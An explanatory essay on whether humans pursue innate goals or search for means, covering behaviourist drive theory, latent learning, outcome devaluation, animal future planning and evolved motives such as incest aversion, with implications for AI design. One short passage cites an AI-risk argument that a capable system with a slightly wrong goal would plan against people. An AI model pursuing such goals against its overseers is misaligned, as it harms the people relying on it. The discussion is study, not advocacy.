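# Are humans agents with innate goals or searchers for means? The evidence, and what it implies for AI design

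## The question and the two models

Most psychologists, biologists and AI researchers agree that humans are goal-directed agents, meaning that they act to bring things about. They disagree about where the goals come from and how people find ways of reaching them. One long-standing answer is that evolution supplies the goals, and that whatever a person does ultimately serves them. Another is that people can take up almost any goal and then look for a way to reach it. The disagreement matters to engineers who want to build machines with human-like abilities, because they have to decide which goals, if any, to build in.

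A woman comes home hungry, finds the fridge empty and goes out to buy food. On the innate-goal model, natural selection gave her a drive for food, which humans share with other animals, so she never chose to want it. She also didn't have to work out the walk to the corner shop tonight, because the pleasure of eating reinforced earlier trips there, and hunger now brings up the wish for food and the familiar route together.

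In the search model, the same woman has a goal, getting something to eat, and can think of several ways to reach it: the corner shop, the supermarket, a delivery, the neighbour, a tin at the back of the cupboard. She checks them against what she knows (the corner shop shuts at eight, the supermarket is cheaper but a drive away) and stops at one that will do. If she had wanted flowers instead, she would have searched in the same way. Someone watching her lock the front door couldn't tell which model described her correctly.

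The contrast in this form comes from Pavel Prudkov, a researcher at the company Cogsydata in Jerusalem, who has published on the problem since at least 2010. Prudkov (2025), in *On the construction of artificial general intelligence*, starts from what he calls the correspondence between goals and means. An agent has many methods for dealing with the world, but only some suit its current goal, so something has to match methods to the goal. A match doesn't guarantee success, because the world is more complex than the agent, but the agent can't start without one. Prudkov identifies two conventional accounts of how the match comes about.

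On the innate account, an agent gets its basic goals and means together, when it is born or built. It acts on these directly, or on others that it learns using innate criteria such as pain, pleasure and fear. Prudkov includes habits in this account because a habit supplies a result and a method together, whatever the situation. On the search account, the agent forms its goals and means independently. Everyday experience seems to support this, since people can reach one goal by many methods and use one method for many goals. But if nothing ties a goal to its means in advance, the agent can pair them only by searching through the possible means.

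Prudkov rejects both models as accounts of humans. He grants that people have innate mechanisms for survival and reproduction, but he thinks these can't explain how diverse human actions are or how quickly they change. His earlier paper, *Distinctively human motivation and another view on human evolution*, argues that other animals' motives stay within their innate drives, while people form long-term goals with no biological basis. He thinks the search model fails because the number of possible means quickly becomes enormous, and people clearly don't search through them.

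Prudkov doesn't think combining the two accounts helps, either. Dual-process theories, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous, divide the mind into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Prudkov equates System 1 with the innate account and System 2 with the search account. He argues that if the division were real, time pressure should leave only System 1 working and change the kind of thinking people do, and he cites experiments that count against this. He proposes instead that people construct a goal and its means together.

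### Goals, means and what counts as innate

A goal is a state of the agent or of the world that the agent acts to bring about or keep. A means is an action or method the agent uses to reach a goal. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) illustrates the difference between bringing about a state and keeping one with a self-driving car, which discards its destination on arrival, and a thermostat, which continues to hold the room within a range of temperatures. Goals don't require language. Prudkov points out that animals direct their behaviour at the future without words for it.

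Goals also differ from desires, which may not affect behaviour, and from habits, which may continue after the reason for them has gone. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) give the example of someone whose goal is to run the Boston marathon. That person trains, eats well and turns up for the race, because a goal steers behaviour towards whatever makes success more likely.

Goals also combine with knowledge, and experimenters use this to tell goals from habits. They let a rat learn where the water is in a maze, then move the water. They attribute the rat's behaviour to a goal if it soon stops going to the old spot, and to habit if it keeps going there. The hungry woman faces a similar test when she finds the corner shop closed.

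"Innate" is harder to define. The philosopher Matteo Mameli and the biologist Patrick Bateson reviewed many candidate definitions in *Innateness and the sciences* (2006) and found none entirely satisfactory. "Present at birth" includes things learned in the womb and excludes much sexual and parental behaviour that people ordinarily call innate but that appears only in adulthood. Genes don't distinguish innate traits from others either, because they influence every trait and determine none on their own.

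A more promising definition counts a trait as innate if it reliably appears at a certain stage of life. A similar definition is workable for goals, where a goal is innate if it develops reliably across the species' normal environments, whether or not newborns have it. This definition shares the weakness that Mameli and Bateson found in the first. Parental behaviour may appear at the expected stage in every generation even though some of its details depend on childhood experience, so showing that a goal is innate in this sense doesn't show that learning played no part in it.

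A built-in criterion is a standard, fixed by evolution or by a designer, for scoring outcomes as better or worse. The agent need not represent it as a goal, or at all. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher Samir Okasha (2022) distinguishes two easily confused ways of attributing goals to animals. Sometimes biologists mean that an animal has a mental picture of some state and acts to reach it. At other times they treat the animal *as if* it were pursuing survival and reproduction, as when they say that female rats kill malformed offspring because the rats don't want to waste resources on them. That explanation can be useful even if the rats never have such a thought.

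Okasha also discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. They respond mainly to light, but natural selection probably favoured this movement for a benefit associated with light, such as avoiding predators. An organism can therefore be guided by one thing even though its behaviour evolved because of another. Similarly, the woman with the empty fridge wants supper and need not be thinking about reproductive success.

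### Final and instrumental goals

People have final goals, which they want for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which they want for what they lead to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, illustrates the difference in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) with a trip to buy chocolate. Someone wants chocolate, so they want to drive to the supermarket, so they want their car keys. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket. The person immediately stops wanting the keys or the drive, but they still want chocolate as much as before, so they order a chocolate pizza instead.

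Yudkowsky puts this into a standard formula from decision theory. An agent scores an action *A* by its expected utility:

EU(*A*) = Σ U(*O*) × P(*O* | *A*)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes *O*. U(*O*) is how much the agent values an outcome, and P(*O* | *A*) is how likely the agent thinks that outcome is if it takes action *A*. In his example, someone's sister has pneumonia. Her survival is worth 1 and her death 0. With penicillin she has a 90% chance of living, and without it 30%, so giving penicillin scores 0.9 and withholding it 0.3.

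Her sibling's final goal, that she lives, is in U. The wish to give her penicillin comes entirely from P. If the sibling came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, they would want not to give it to her, even though U had not changed.

Defenders of the innate-goal model can treat almost any unusual pursuit as instrumental. For example, no early human wanted to pass an accountancy exam, but passing one leads to a job, and the job to food, a home and perhaps a partner, so the student may be serving very old goals by a new route. A critic needs a case where someone continues a pursuit after it has stopped serving such goals.

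In principle, we can tell the two kinds of goal apart as in the chocolate story, by taking away the consequence and seeing whether the wish survives. This is hard in practice because English uses "want" for both kinds, and Yudkowsky suspects that people don't even store the history of how they came to value things. Asking them may therefore do little to settle which kind of goal they have.

### Varied behaviour and varied goals

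Behaviour can vary enormously while the final goal stays the same. William James made this point in 1890, in a passage that the Bactra Review's page on *Brainchildren* reprints. Iron filings follow a fixed path straight towards a magnet, and if a card is in the way they press against it. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if someone builds a wall between them he climbs it or finds another way round.

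The philosopher Ernest Nagel later treated this flexibility as one of the marks of goal-directedness, as Okasha recounts. Nagel called it plasticity, meaning that a system can reach its goal by different pathways and from different starting points. He paired it with persistence, a system's internal adjustments to stay on course when something disturbs it. His example was the body's regulation of water in the blood. So on Nagel's view, we should expect an agent with a fixed goal to vary its behaviour in a changeable world.

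Prudkov observes that a chess program's particular moves are hard to predict, but that it plays to win in every game because its makers designed it that way. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, and after two moves each there are 197,281 possible sequences. A strong program may play a line that nobody has seen before, and even its programmers may be unable to say what it will do next.

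The chess example weakens one of Prudkov's own arguments. He holds that innate goals can't explain the diversity of human action, but in chess a fixed goal leads to very diverse play, and human surroundings are far more varied than a chessboard. Diverse behaviour doesn't count against the innate-goal model unless someone shows that people's *final* goals also vary in ways that no built-in criterion explains.

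The inference also fails in the other direction. Two people may walk to the same shop, one to eat and the other to see the cashier, who is a friend.

### Where a goal comes from and how the means are found

"Innate" describes where a goal comes from, and "searching" describes how an agent finds the means to reach it. The two terms are not opposite ends of a scale from instinct to intelligence, so an agent can have innate goals and still search for means.

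In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah isolates the question of means by comparing two programs that play tic-tac-toe identically. One chooses each move by minimax, which searches the possible continuations and assumes the opponent will always reply as well as possible. The other looks up its move in a giant table that covers every position.

Then someone reverses the rules, so that three in a row now loses. The minimax program, which takes the rules as an input, still plays perfectly. The table program keeps making its old moves and loses to any half-competent opponent. A programmer decided what each program should achieve. The programs differ in how they choose moves, and this difference shows only when circumstances change.

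Shah doesn't think search defines goal-directedness, though. A program could search its options for actions that begin with the letter A, and few people would call that pursuing a goal. He also says that many humans are goal-directed without having a goal "baked into the brain" that they use to choose actions.

The chess program is thus a mixed case. Its goal comes from outside and is fixed before the first game, as in the innate-goal model, but it finds its moves by searching, as in the search model. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, shogi and Go, is an example. Prudkov groups it with the innate architecture because its designers chose in advance the criterion it learns by, but it also searches through possible continuations before each move.

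A person could be like this too, with a few evolved final goals and a very flexible way of finding means to them. Or people could form new final goals and then pursue them mostly by habit, with hardly any search. Prudkov notes that "innately" and "separately" aren't antonyms, and neither are "jointly" and "arbitrarily", which leaves room for his own proposal. It also means evidence about how people plan can't establish where their goals come from.

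### What each model suggests building

The two models suggest different projects for an AI designer. A designer who takes the innate-goal model as the guide to human intelligence will concentrate on choosing a good criterion and training a system on it. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, that criterion is a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Prudkov places today's neural networks in this tradition because their training optimises a criterion their designers chose beforehand.

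Someone who starts from the search model will try to build a general problem-solver that accepts any goal a user gives it, and will focus mainly on making the search efficient. Prudkov places the rule-based symbolic programs of early AI in this category. Many practical systems have both external and internal goals. *What is an intelligent system?* defines external goals as those that come from the tasks users request, and internal goals as those that come from developers' criteria, such as safety, or from the subgoals that a larger task requires.

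The choice between the two models affects what can go wrong with an AI. Shah sets out a common argument for AI risk, that a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would make long-term plans that work against people. If a machine's final goals are the ones its designers built in, it is very important to get them right at the start. A correct start guarantees much less if the machine forms new final goals as it goes along, so the designers also have to think about its upbringing. Prudkov wants this second kind of agent. It would have no basic goals, and a tutor would lead it from simple situations to harder ones, much as adults bring up a child.

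## The behaviourist account of drives and reinforcement

Behaviourism was the most ambitious attempt to make the innate-goal model work. The behaviourists dominated American psychology for much of the first half of the twentieth century and tried to explain behaviour from what an observer can record: the stimuli that reach an animal, the responses it makes and what follows them. Many of them assumed only a few innate drives and thought the rest of behaviour came from learning, which attached new actions and objects to those drives.

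The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb described the classical version in *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)* (1955). In this version, an animal stays more or less inactive until hunger, pain or sexual excitement arouses it, or until it meets something it associates with one of these. Hebb compared the animal to a car with separate steering and engine, in which learned connections between stimuli and responses steer and drives supply the power. He wrote that once theorists began listing the drives, they found it hard to avoid including five: hunger, thirst, pain, maternal drives and sex.

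### Hull's formula

Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, turned this picture into mathematics in his 1943 book *Principles of Behavior*. UTEP's *Kenneth Spence*, a University of Texas at El Paso page on one of Hull's students, gives the main idea as a multiplication:

reaction potential = habit strength × drive

Reaction potential is the strength of an animal's tendency to make a certain response to a certain stimulus. Habit strength measures how firmly past rewards have connected that stimulus and response, and drive measures the animal's current need.

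In a 1949 revision, *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, Hull proposed that habit strength grows with the number of rewarded trials, *N*, as 1 − 10^(−*aN*), where *a* is a constant. If *a* is 0.03, habit strength is 0.50 after ten rewards, 0.75 after twenty and 0.94 after forty. The strength of the response depends on habit strength multiplied by drive. Suppose drive is 2 in a rat that ate recently and 10 in a hungry one. A recently fed rat with forty rewards scores 0.94 × 2, or about 1.9, while a hungry rat with only ten scores 0.50 × 10, or 5, so the less practised rat should respond more strongly. A rat with no drive should not respond, however well it has learned.

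Varied behaviour comes from competition between responses. Hull assumed that animals are born with several possible responses to each need, and that these are more likely to end the need than random responses. Rewards then strengthen some of them more than others. If two incompatible responses are both strong enough to occur, the animal makes the stronger one. Two equally hungry people can therefore act differently, one going to the fridge and the other to a restaurant, if they have different histories of reward. The same person can also go to different places when hungry at home and at work.

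Hull's 1949 version of the theory also included the size of the reward, the delay before it and the intensity of the stimulus as multipliers. As late as 1961, the psychologist Judson Brown, in *The Motivation of Behavior*, called the theory, as amended by others, "probably the most useful theory of motivation we possess".

### Poker chips and grapes

Behaviourists used secondary reinforcement to connect drives to the many things people do besides eating, drinking and escaping pain. A primary reinforcer, such as food, strengthens the response before it because it reduces a need. A secondary reinforcer starts out neutral and comes to strengthen responses too by repeatedly occurring together with something that is already reinforcing.

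John Wolfe showed this with poker chips at the Yale primate laboratories in 1936. Natural History's *Pick from the Past* describes how he trained six young chimpanzees to use a slot machine that gave one grape per chip. The chimpanzees cared little for the chips at first. One of them, Moos, watched Wolfe put in a chip, then picked another off the floor, pushed it into the slot and held his hand in the food cup until the grape dropped. Once the chimpanzees knew that chips could be exchanged for grapes, they would work to get chips. In 1937 John Cowles taught chimpanzees new tasks with tokens as the only immediate reward, letting them trade the tokens for food afterwards. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite both experiments as evidence that chimpanzees connect a token with the value of the food and respond to the two in similar ways.

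Money fits the same pattern for people, and a behaviourist can extend the account to praise, exam results and job titles. The extended account predicts that people will eventually stop working for something that no longer leads to any primary reward, just as a chimpanzee should gradually lose interest in a chip it can no longer exchange for grapes.

### Skinner's selection by consequences

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought that psychology could do without goals inside the animal. Some writers had taken Wolfe's chimpanzees as evidence of higher mental processes, with the chip serving as a symbol. Skinner recalled in *Cumulative Record* that he answered them by conditioning a rat to behave in a similar way.

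Skinner set out his general argument in *Selection by Consequences* (1981). Natural selection produced eyes without anyone wanting animals to see, because animals that saw better left more offspring. Skinner thought reinforcement works on an individual's actions in much the same way. In his account, a rat presses a lever because food followed its earlier presses, and saying that it imagines future food adds nothing to the explanation. He regarded human behaviour as the joint product of natural selection, reinforcement during a person's life and the special conditions that a culture maintains.

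This explains why behaviour can look purposeful when nobody has a purpose in mind. But in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior* (2022), the psychologist Cristiano Castelfranchi argues that the explanation leaves out a difference inside the agent between habits and goals. He describes a habit as a rule in which a situation triggers an action together with an expectation of the result. A driver brakes at a red light and expects the car to slow down, and the rule gets stronger if it does. With a goal, the agent starts from the result it wants, compares it with the world, and looks for an action to close the gap. As with Shah's two tic-tac-toe programs, habits and goals may produce the same behaviour in ordinary situations.

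### Learning a maze without food

Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, thought his fellow behaviourists saw the rat as too passive. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, they liked to compare learning to a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing responses. Tolman thought rats also learn the layout of their surroundings.

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze of T-shaped junctions, a design summarised in *Tell me why*, a review of research on memory. One group found food at the end every day and steadily improved. Another never found food and improved little. The third found nothing for ten days and then found food on day 11. If rats learn only when a reward strengthens their responses, this group should have started improving slowly from that point. Instead, its errors fell sharply by the next day, and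 it even overtook the group that had found food every day. The rats had learned about the maze without showing it, which psychologists call latent learning.

A defender of reinforcement can point out that the unfed rats did get a small reward, because reaching the end got them out of the maze. Hull's 1949 formula could also explain the sudden improvement. It multiplies habit strength by a factor for the size of the reward, so a habit could have little effect on behaviour while the reward is tiny and a much larger effect when food arrives. But this explanation requires the rats to learn almost as much from leaving a maze as from finding a meal. Reward would then affect learning much less than it affects whether the animal uses what it has learned, which is close to Tolman's view. Later researchers have found latent learning in mazes with and without doors that stop rats turning back, although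 *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* also describes evidence that the kind of unrewarded exposure rats get considerably affects how they learn afterwards.

Tolman's claim that rats have something like a map of the maze has weaker support. In 1946 he and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by a roundabout route, then blocked it and offered a fan of new paths. Of the 53 rats, 19 chose the path that led towards the food. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviewed 47 experiments with this design and found that animals or people took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of them. More often, they preferred paths next to the old route or had no preference.

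Tolman did not think he was overthrowing behaviourism. In *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, Delmore (2024) argues that he was continuing an old dispute among behaviourists about how far psychologists should defer to physiology, and that he meant his "maps" largely as a metaphor.

### Making the reward worthless

Latent learning shows that rats can learn things without being rewarded for them, but it doesn't show that a rat presses a lever *in order to* get food. Feeding the rat until it is full and seeing whether it stops pressing wouldn't settle the question. Hull's formula also predicts that the rat would stop, because a full rat has less drive to do anything.

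Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson avoided this problem in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). They gave hungry rats two kinds of food pellet, one when the rat pressed a lever and the other regardless of what it did. They then let some rats eat the lever food and gave them an injection that made them ill, and did the same to other rats with the free food. All the rats were still hungry and all had been ill, but only the first group had come to dislike the lever food.

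Finally, Adams and Dickinson gave the rats the lever again, this time without food, so that the rats couldn't learn anything new about what pressing led to. The rats that had come to dislike the lever food pressed less than the others. Nothing bad had ever directly followed a lever press, so a habit strengthened by past rewards should have been equally strong in both groups. The rats apparently combined the knowledge that the lever produced this food with the knowledge that the food was now disgusting.

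This procedure, outcome devaluation, became the standard test of whether an action is goal-directed. It also showed that the older behaviourists had been partly right. In 1982 Adams reported that rats trained with 100 rewarded presses pressed less once the food was devalued, but that rats trained with 500 kept pressing for food they no longer wanted, because practice had turned a goal-directed action into a habit.

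The same thing should happen in people, who practise some actions thousands of times. Sanne de Wit and colleagues tried to produce it in five experiments, reported in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018). They used four published tasks, in which people learned to respond for rewards or to avoid something unpleasant, and compared shorter with longer training. Longer training did not make people less sensitive to a change in the value of the outcome in any of the experiments. Two of them were attempts to repeat the only published experiment that had found the effect in people.

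These failures don't show that people lack habits, because a few days in a laboratory may be too short to form one, and volunteers who know they are in an experiment probably pay more attention than someone driving home. But the theory takes well-practised responses as its basic unit, and these have proved surprisingly hard to produce in people under controlled conditions. That is a problem for the behaviourist account of how people find means. It is little evidence about where their goals come from, since Adams and Dickinson's rats also had a goal, food.

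### Monkeys, schoolchildren and the problem of extra drives

Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, asked whether animals need one of the usual drives to act. In *Learning Motivated by a Manipulation Drive* (1950), he, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer put a mechanical puzzle made of latches into the cages of four rhesus monkeys for twelve days. The monkeys learned to open it even though they got no food or other reward for doing so, and in later tests they did much better than four monkeys that had not practised. When the experimenters then put food inside, the monkeys performed worse.

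Hebb collected similar cases. A city school told its 600 or so pupils, aged 6 to 15, that they didn't have to work unless they wanted to. It punished pupils who disturbed others by sending them out to play, and rewarded good behaviour with more work. Within a day or two, all of them preferred working, within limits. In another experiment, at McGill University, students earned $20 a day, then a very good wage, to lie still and see, hear and touch almost nothing. They had food on request and no pain. After four to eight hours they became increasingly unhappy, and some asked repeatedly to hear a recording of an old stock-market report. One student who badly needed money gave up the $20 for hard labour at $7 or $8 a day.

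Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) trace the idea that activity and exploration are innate in animals to Robert Woodworth, who proposed it in 1918. Robert White argued in 1959 that much behaviour aims only to have an effect on the world. On this view, hunger more often interrupts an animal's activity than starts it.

Behaviourists could easily reply by adding a drive for exploration, curiosity or manipulation. Hebb accepted that psychologists needed such a drive if they were going to talk about drives at all. He thought a single tendency to seek varied stimulation could explain the behaviour of Harlow's monkeys, the students in isolation and some rats at McGill that often took a longer, more variable path to food instead of a short one.

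An added drive explains behaviour only if there is evidence for the drive apart from that behaviour. Hunger meets this test because an experimenter can withhold food and predict what the animal will do next. A puzzle drive inferred only from the fact that monkeys open puzzles can't explain why they open them. Curiosity has better support, because when the McGill experimenters withheld stimulation, much as others withhold food, the students came to want it more.

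But Hebb cited other cases that curiosity doesn't explain. Young chimpanzees reared in a nursery feared strangers who had never hurt them. Chimpanzees panicked at a model of a human head. Saccharin worked as a reward even though it provides no nourishment. A theorist could add a drive for each of these, and Hebb admitted that he couldn't decisively refute anyone who did, but he warned that "we must not multiply drives beyond reason." If theorists add a drive for every new finding, no finding can count against the theory. The chimpanzees' unlearned fears are evidence against the short list of drives, though, not against innate motives in general.

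Even a well-supported curiosity drive doesn't explain why people have the particular interests they do. It can explain why a bored student wants to listen to something, but the student listened to stock prices because that was the recording the experimenters had. Someone who has studied beetles for thirty years may well have started out of curiosity, but a drive for variety doesn't explain why they chose beetles, and it seems to predict that they would have moved on.

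### Whether animals can act for tomorrow's needs

Prudkov's contrast between people and other animals relies on drive theory being right about the animals. He describes an animal as passive when its needs are satisfied and its situation is neither new nor dangerous, which is hard to reconcile with monkeys that worked at the same latches for days. He also holds that an animal can form a learned motive only while a basic drive is active. He concludes that apes don't make tools or store sticks for later use, although they are clever enough to.

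Prudkov traced this idea, now called the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, to the German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler in 1917. It holds that only humans can act to meet a need they don't yet have. Prudkov wrote that decades of research had produced no data against it, but his paper cites nothing later than 2005, and the best-known tests came soon afterwards.

In *Apes Save Tools for Future Use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught bonobos and orangutans to get food out of an apparatus with a tool. They then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose from suitable and useless tools. The ape was sent to a waiting room for an hour while they removed everything it had left behind. It could get the food only if it had taken a suitable tool with it and brought it back. The apes did this more often than expected by chance, and some did it after an overnight delay of 14 hours.

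So apes can store tools, contrary to what Prudkov says. The result doesn't refute the hypothesis, however, because the apes may already have wanted the food when they picked up the tool, as the psychologist Thomas Suddendorf objected at the time. Behaviourist ideas may also be enough to explain the result. In *What Can Associative Learning Do for Planning?* (2018), Johan Lind simulated the experiment with a simple learning model and reproduced the apes' behaviour through secondary reinforcement. In the model, the tool acquires value from the food it leads to, as Wolfe's poker chips did.

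Western scrub-jays, which hide food and come back for it later, provide a harder test. In *Planning for the Future by Western Scrub-Jays* (2007), Caroline Raby and colleagues shut jays in one of two rooms each morning, only one of which ever had breakfast. One evening the experimenters unexpectedly gave the jays nuts that they could hide in either room, and the jays hid about three times as many in the room without breakfast. An association between that room and hunger might explain this result, but it wouldn't explain the result of a second experiment, in which both rooms offered breakfast, each with a different food. The jays tended to hide in each room the food it didn't normally provide.

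Sérgio Correia, Dickinson and Nicola Clayton separated present from future appetite in another 2007 experiment. Jays that have just eaten a lot of one food usually prefer to store another. In this experiment, some jays would be full of the other food by the time they could recover what they had hidden. Those birds learned to store the food they were tired of at the time but would want later. The experiments used few birds, and Suddendorf and his colleague Michael Corballis still weren't persuaded, but the hypothesis rules out this kind of result.

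If the jays do plan for tomorrow, they are still planning for food, so Prudkov's larger claim, that animals' goals never go beyond their innate drives, could be true even if the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis is false. But his argument about people becomes harder to make, because acting for a future need would no longer distinguish them from other animals. A worker who saves for a pension may be doing the same thing as the jays, over a longer period.

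## The argument for evolved motives

The behaviourists wanted a short list of drives but kept finding behaviour that it didn't explain. Evolutionary psychologists, who study the mind as a product of natural selection, think any complete list must be long. In *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005) support this with a general argument that learning has to start from values that nobody learned. They complain that psychologists have spent a century calling motives that didn't fit their theories "learned" without having to specify how people learn them, or from what.

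### Why observation can't supply values

The argument is modelled on a dispute about language. The linguist Noam Chomsky held that children end up knowing more grammar than the speech around them could teach. Tooby and colleagues agree, but they noticed that this never persuaded the sceptics. Grammatical patterns do seem to be present in what people say, so someone may yet invent a general learning method that finds them. They wanted a case where the thing to be learned is absent from anything the learner could observe, and found it in the philosopher David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is".

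An animal has to rank outcomes in order to choose between them, but its senses don't give it the ranking. Faced with the same baby, a parent cares for it, a predator wants to eat it, a louse lives on it and an ant walks round it. People differ too. A woman may desire her husband, while his adult daughter finds the idea of desiring him repellent. These differences must come from the animals and people themselves. A learning method with no preferences of its own, whether it works by association, logic or induction, can only find patterns in its input, and value isn't among them. People value some outcomes over others, so at least part of that valuing must come from the way their brains develop.

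The expected-utility formula shows the same thing. In the pneumonia example, the sibling could learn from enough medical records how much penicillin improves the sister's chances, but no number of records would establish that her survival is worth more than her death. Someone who preferred her death could read the same records and conclude that they should withhold the penicillin.

Tooby and colleagues argue against the view that children get their values from other people. They say that watching people choose isn't enough, because an observer sees the option they took but not the ones they passed over. They add that children refuse food their parents urge them to eat, teenagers at religious schools often ignore what they hear there about sex, and people keep pursuing goals for which others punish them.

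These examples show that children don't copy values wholesale, but they may still copy many. A child who copies needs a prior tendency to want what other people want, and that tendency would be a built-in criterion. So the argument holds, but it requires only one such criterion, which a critic of the innate-goal model could accept with very little change to their position.

### From one standard to many

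Tooby and colleagues therefore still have to show that the built-in core has many parts. They ask the reader to imagine a program that chooses food for its kindness, or friends for their flavour and calories. Judging food, mates, children and dangers requires different standards, because a standard that works well for one would be useless or disastrous for another.

To count motives, they propose that if the standards in two areas could both develop from the same built-in core, there is no need to assume two separate motives. Walking, for example, doesn't need its own motive because people walk to get to things they already want, although something must make them weigh the effort, since the same person will walk ten feet for a reward but not ten miles. Eating and sex do need separate motives. This method gives them a long list that includes parenting, friendship, disease, predators, rivals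 and being watched, and they expect scores of others.

The method is reasonable, but the example of the kindly food doesn't apply it. The example shows that adults use different standards for food and friends, and standards can differ even when one value comes entirely from another. Wolfe's chimpanzees could judge a grape by its taste and a poker chip by whether it worked in the slot, but they cared about chips only because chips got them grapes. People might likewise come to value friends because company has come with food, warmth and safety since infancy. To rule this out, someone has to show that learning from simpler motives wouldn't produce the particular motive in question.

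Tooby and colleagues more or less grant this. They say that nobody can sensibly dispute the existence of a built-in core, and that "the real debate is over how large the core set must be". They also accept that experience greatly extends it, for instance when people come to value the steps toward something they already want.

### Snakes and built-in concepts

A preference has to be about something. If natural selection gave people a tendency to avoid snakes, it must also have given them some way to recognize snakes. Tooby and colleagues conclude that built-in values require built-in concepts.

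One part of their snake-avoidance system labels something as a snake from its shape and movement. Another registers how far the snake is from the person, or from someone the person cares about, such as a child. A third makes the situation feel worse as that distance shrinks. The result also has to be comparable with other values, because a parent may need to approach a python to pull a child out of its coils.

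The built-in concept only needs a cue that picks out roughly the right things, and experience can fill in the rest. Experience also adjusts the fear itself. Tooby and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Susan Mineka and others in which animals became more afraid of snakes after seeing another of their kind react with fear to one, while a similar reaction to a rabbit had no such effect. They also cite an older finding that children in American cities often fear snakes, spiders and the dark but seldom fear cars, stoves or stairs, which are far more likely to hurt them. Stories and nervous parents may explain some of this. But Tooby and colleagues use "innate" to mean that something develops reliably, and a fear that needs some learning can still do that.

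Tooby and colleagues also doubt that the snake-avoidance system contains a goal. They think it more likely that people feel worse the closer they are to a snake, though a person could in principle picture a bite, mark it as bad and work backwards to the plan of staying away. Sexual attraction may work in a similar way, drawing people from one step to the next whether or not they have the last step in mind. In both cases evolution has supplied a built-in criterion, and people form goals under its influence, such as getting to the other side of the path. People can therefore have many built-in criteria without having as many innate goals.

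### Incest aversion as a test case

Most people find the idea of sex with a brother or sister disgusting. This disgust is a good candidate for a motive that simpler ones couldn't produce, because hardly anyone could learn it from the consequences of incest. Children of close relatives tend to be less healthy, but to discover this from experience, a person would have to have such a child and compare its health with that of other children.

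In 1891 the Finnish scholar Edvard Westermarck proposed that children who grow up together lose sexual interest in each other. This would usually prevent incest, because children who grow up together are usually siblings. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf later studied a custom in China and Taiwan in which families adopted a baby girl and raised her to marry their son. These marriages produced fewer children and ended in divorce more often than other marriages, particularly when the couple had lived together in the first three years of life.

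Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2003), in *Does morality have a biological basis?*, looked for the same effect in ordinary families. They asked 186 students in California to rank 19 acts by how wrong they were. The acts included killing one's wife, smoking dope, and consensual sex or marriage between a brother and sister. The students also reported how long they had lived with each of their siblings before age 18.

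Among the 112 students with a sibling of the opposite sex, those who had lived with that sibling for longer ranked sibling incest as worse. The correlation was 0.29 overall, 0.40 for men and 0.23 for women, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation for time spent living with a sibling of the same sex was only 0.01, which makes it hard to argue that students from stable, traditional families were just stricter about incest. Students whose parents had stricter attitudes to sex took a slightly harsher view, but this link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for years spent living with the sibling.

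Actual relatedness also made no difference after the same adjustment. Among the thirteen students whose only opposite-sex siblings were step- or adoptive siblings, the correlation was 0.61, although they knew they weren't related to them. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, then proposed a mechanism. People can't see relatedness, and a child couldn't learn which signs indicate it without already knowing who its relatives were, so natural selection must have specified the signs. The researchers suggested two signs. The first is seeing your own mother care for a newborn, which is very good evidence that the baby is your sibling. Younger siblings weren't alive to see this when the older ones were babies, so they have to rely on the second, the number of years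 they live with someone. On this theory, the brain combines the signs into a single estimate of kinship, which affects both how much people help a sibling and how much they dislike the idea of sex with one.

The theory makes the unusual prediction that years spent together should matter for younger siblings but hardly at all for older ones who were there from the start. The researchers tested this with more than 600 people. They asked some how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to give that sibling a kidney. They asked others how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling, and again used the moral rankings. More years together went with more help, more disgust and stronger moral opposition, but only among people who hadn't seen their mother with the newborn sibling.

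The researchers could compare the two signs directly in older siblings, using 128 pairs. Seeing the newborn correlated with helping at 0.32, and at 0.22 after they adjusted for years together. Years together correlated with helping at 0.24, but at only 0.04 after they adjusted for seeing the newborn. Debra Lieberman told Live Science that it takes about 14 or 15 years of living together to match the effect of seeing one's mother raise the sibling.

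General learning can't easily account for this pattern. Even if people lose sexual interest in anyone very familiar, that wouldn't explain why the same years together also make them more generous, or why the number of years makes no difference for someone who was there at the other's birth.

The evidence has weaknesses, though. A correlation of 0.29 means that years together accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the 2003 rankings. The moral rankings in the later paper appear to come from the same 186 students, so they aren't independent support. The researchers also inferred, rather than observed, who had watched their mother with a baby. They assumed it of anyone who had lived with a sibling since the sibling's birth and was certain they had the same mother. Both were true of 84% of older siblings, and the rest often came from families that differed in other ways. However, Lieberman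 and colleagues found that the combined measure predicted helping better than either of its two parts.

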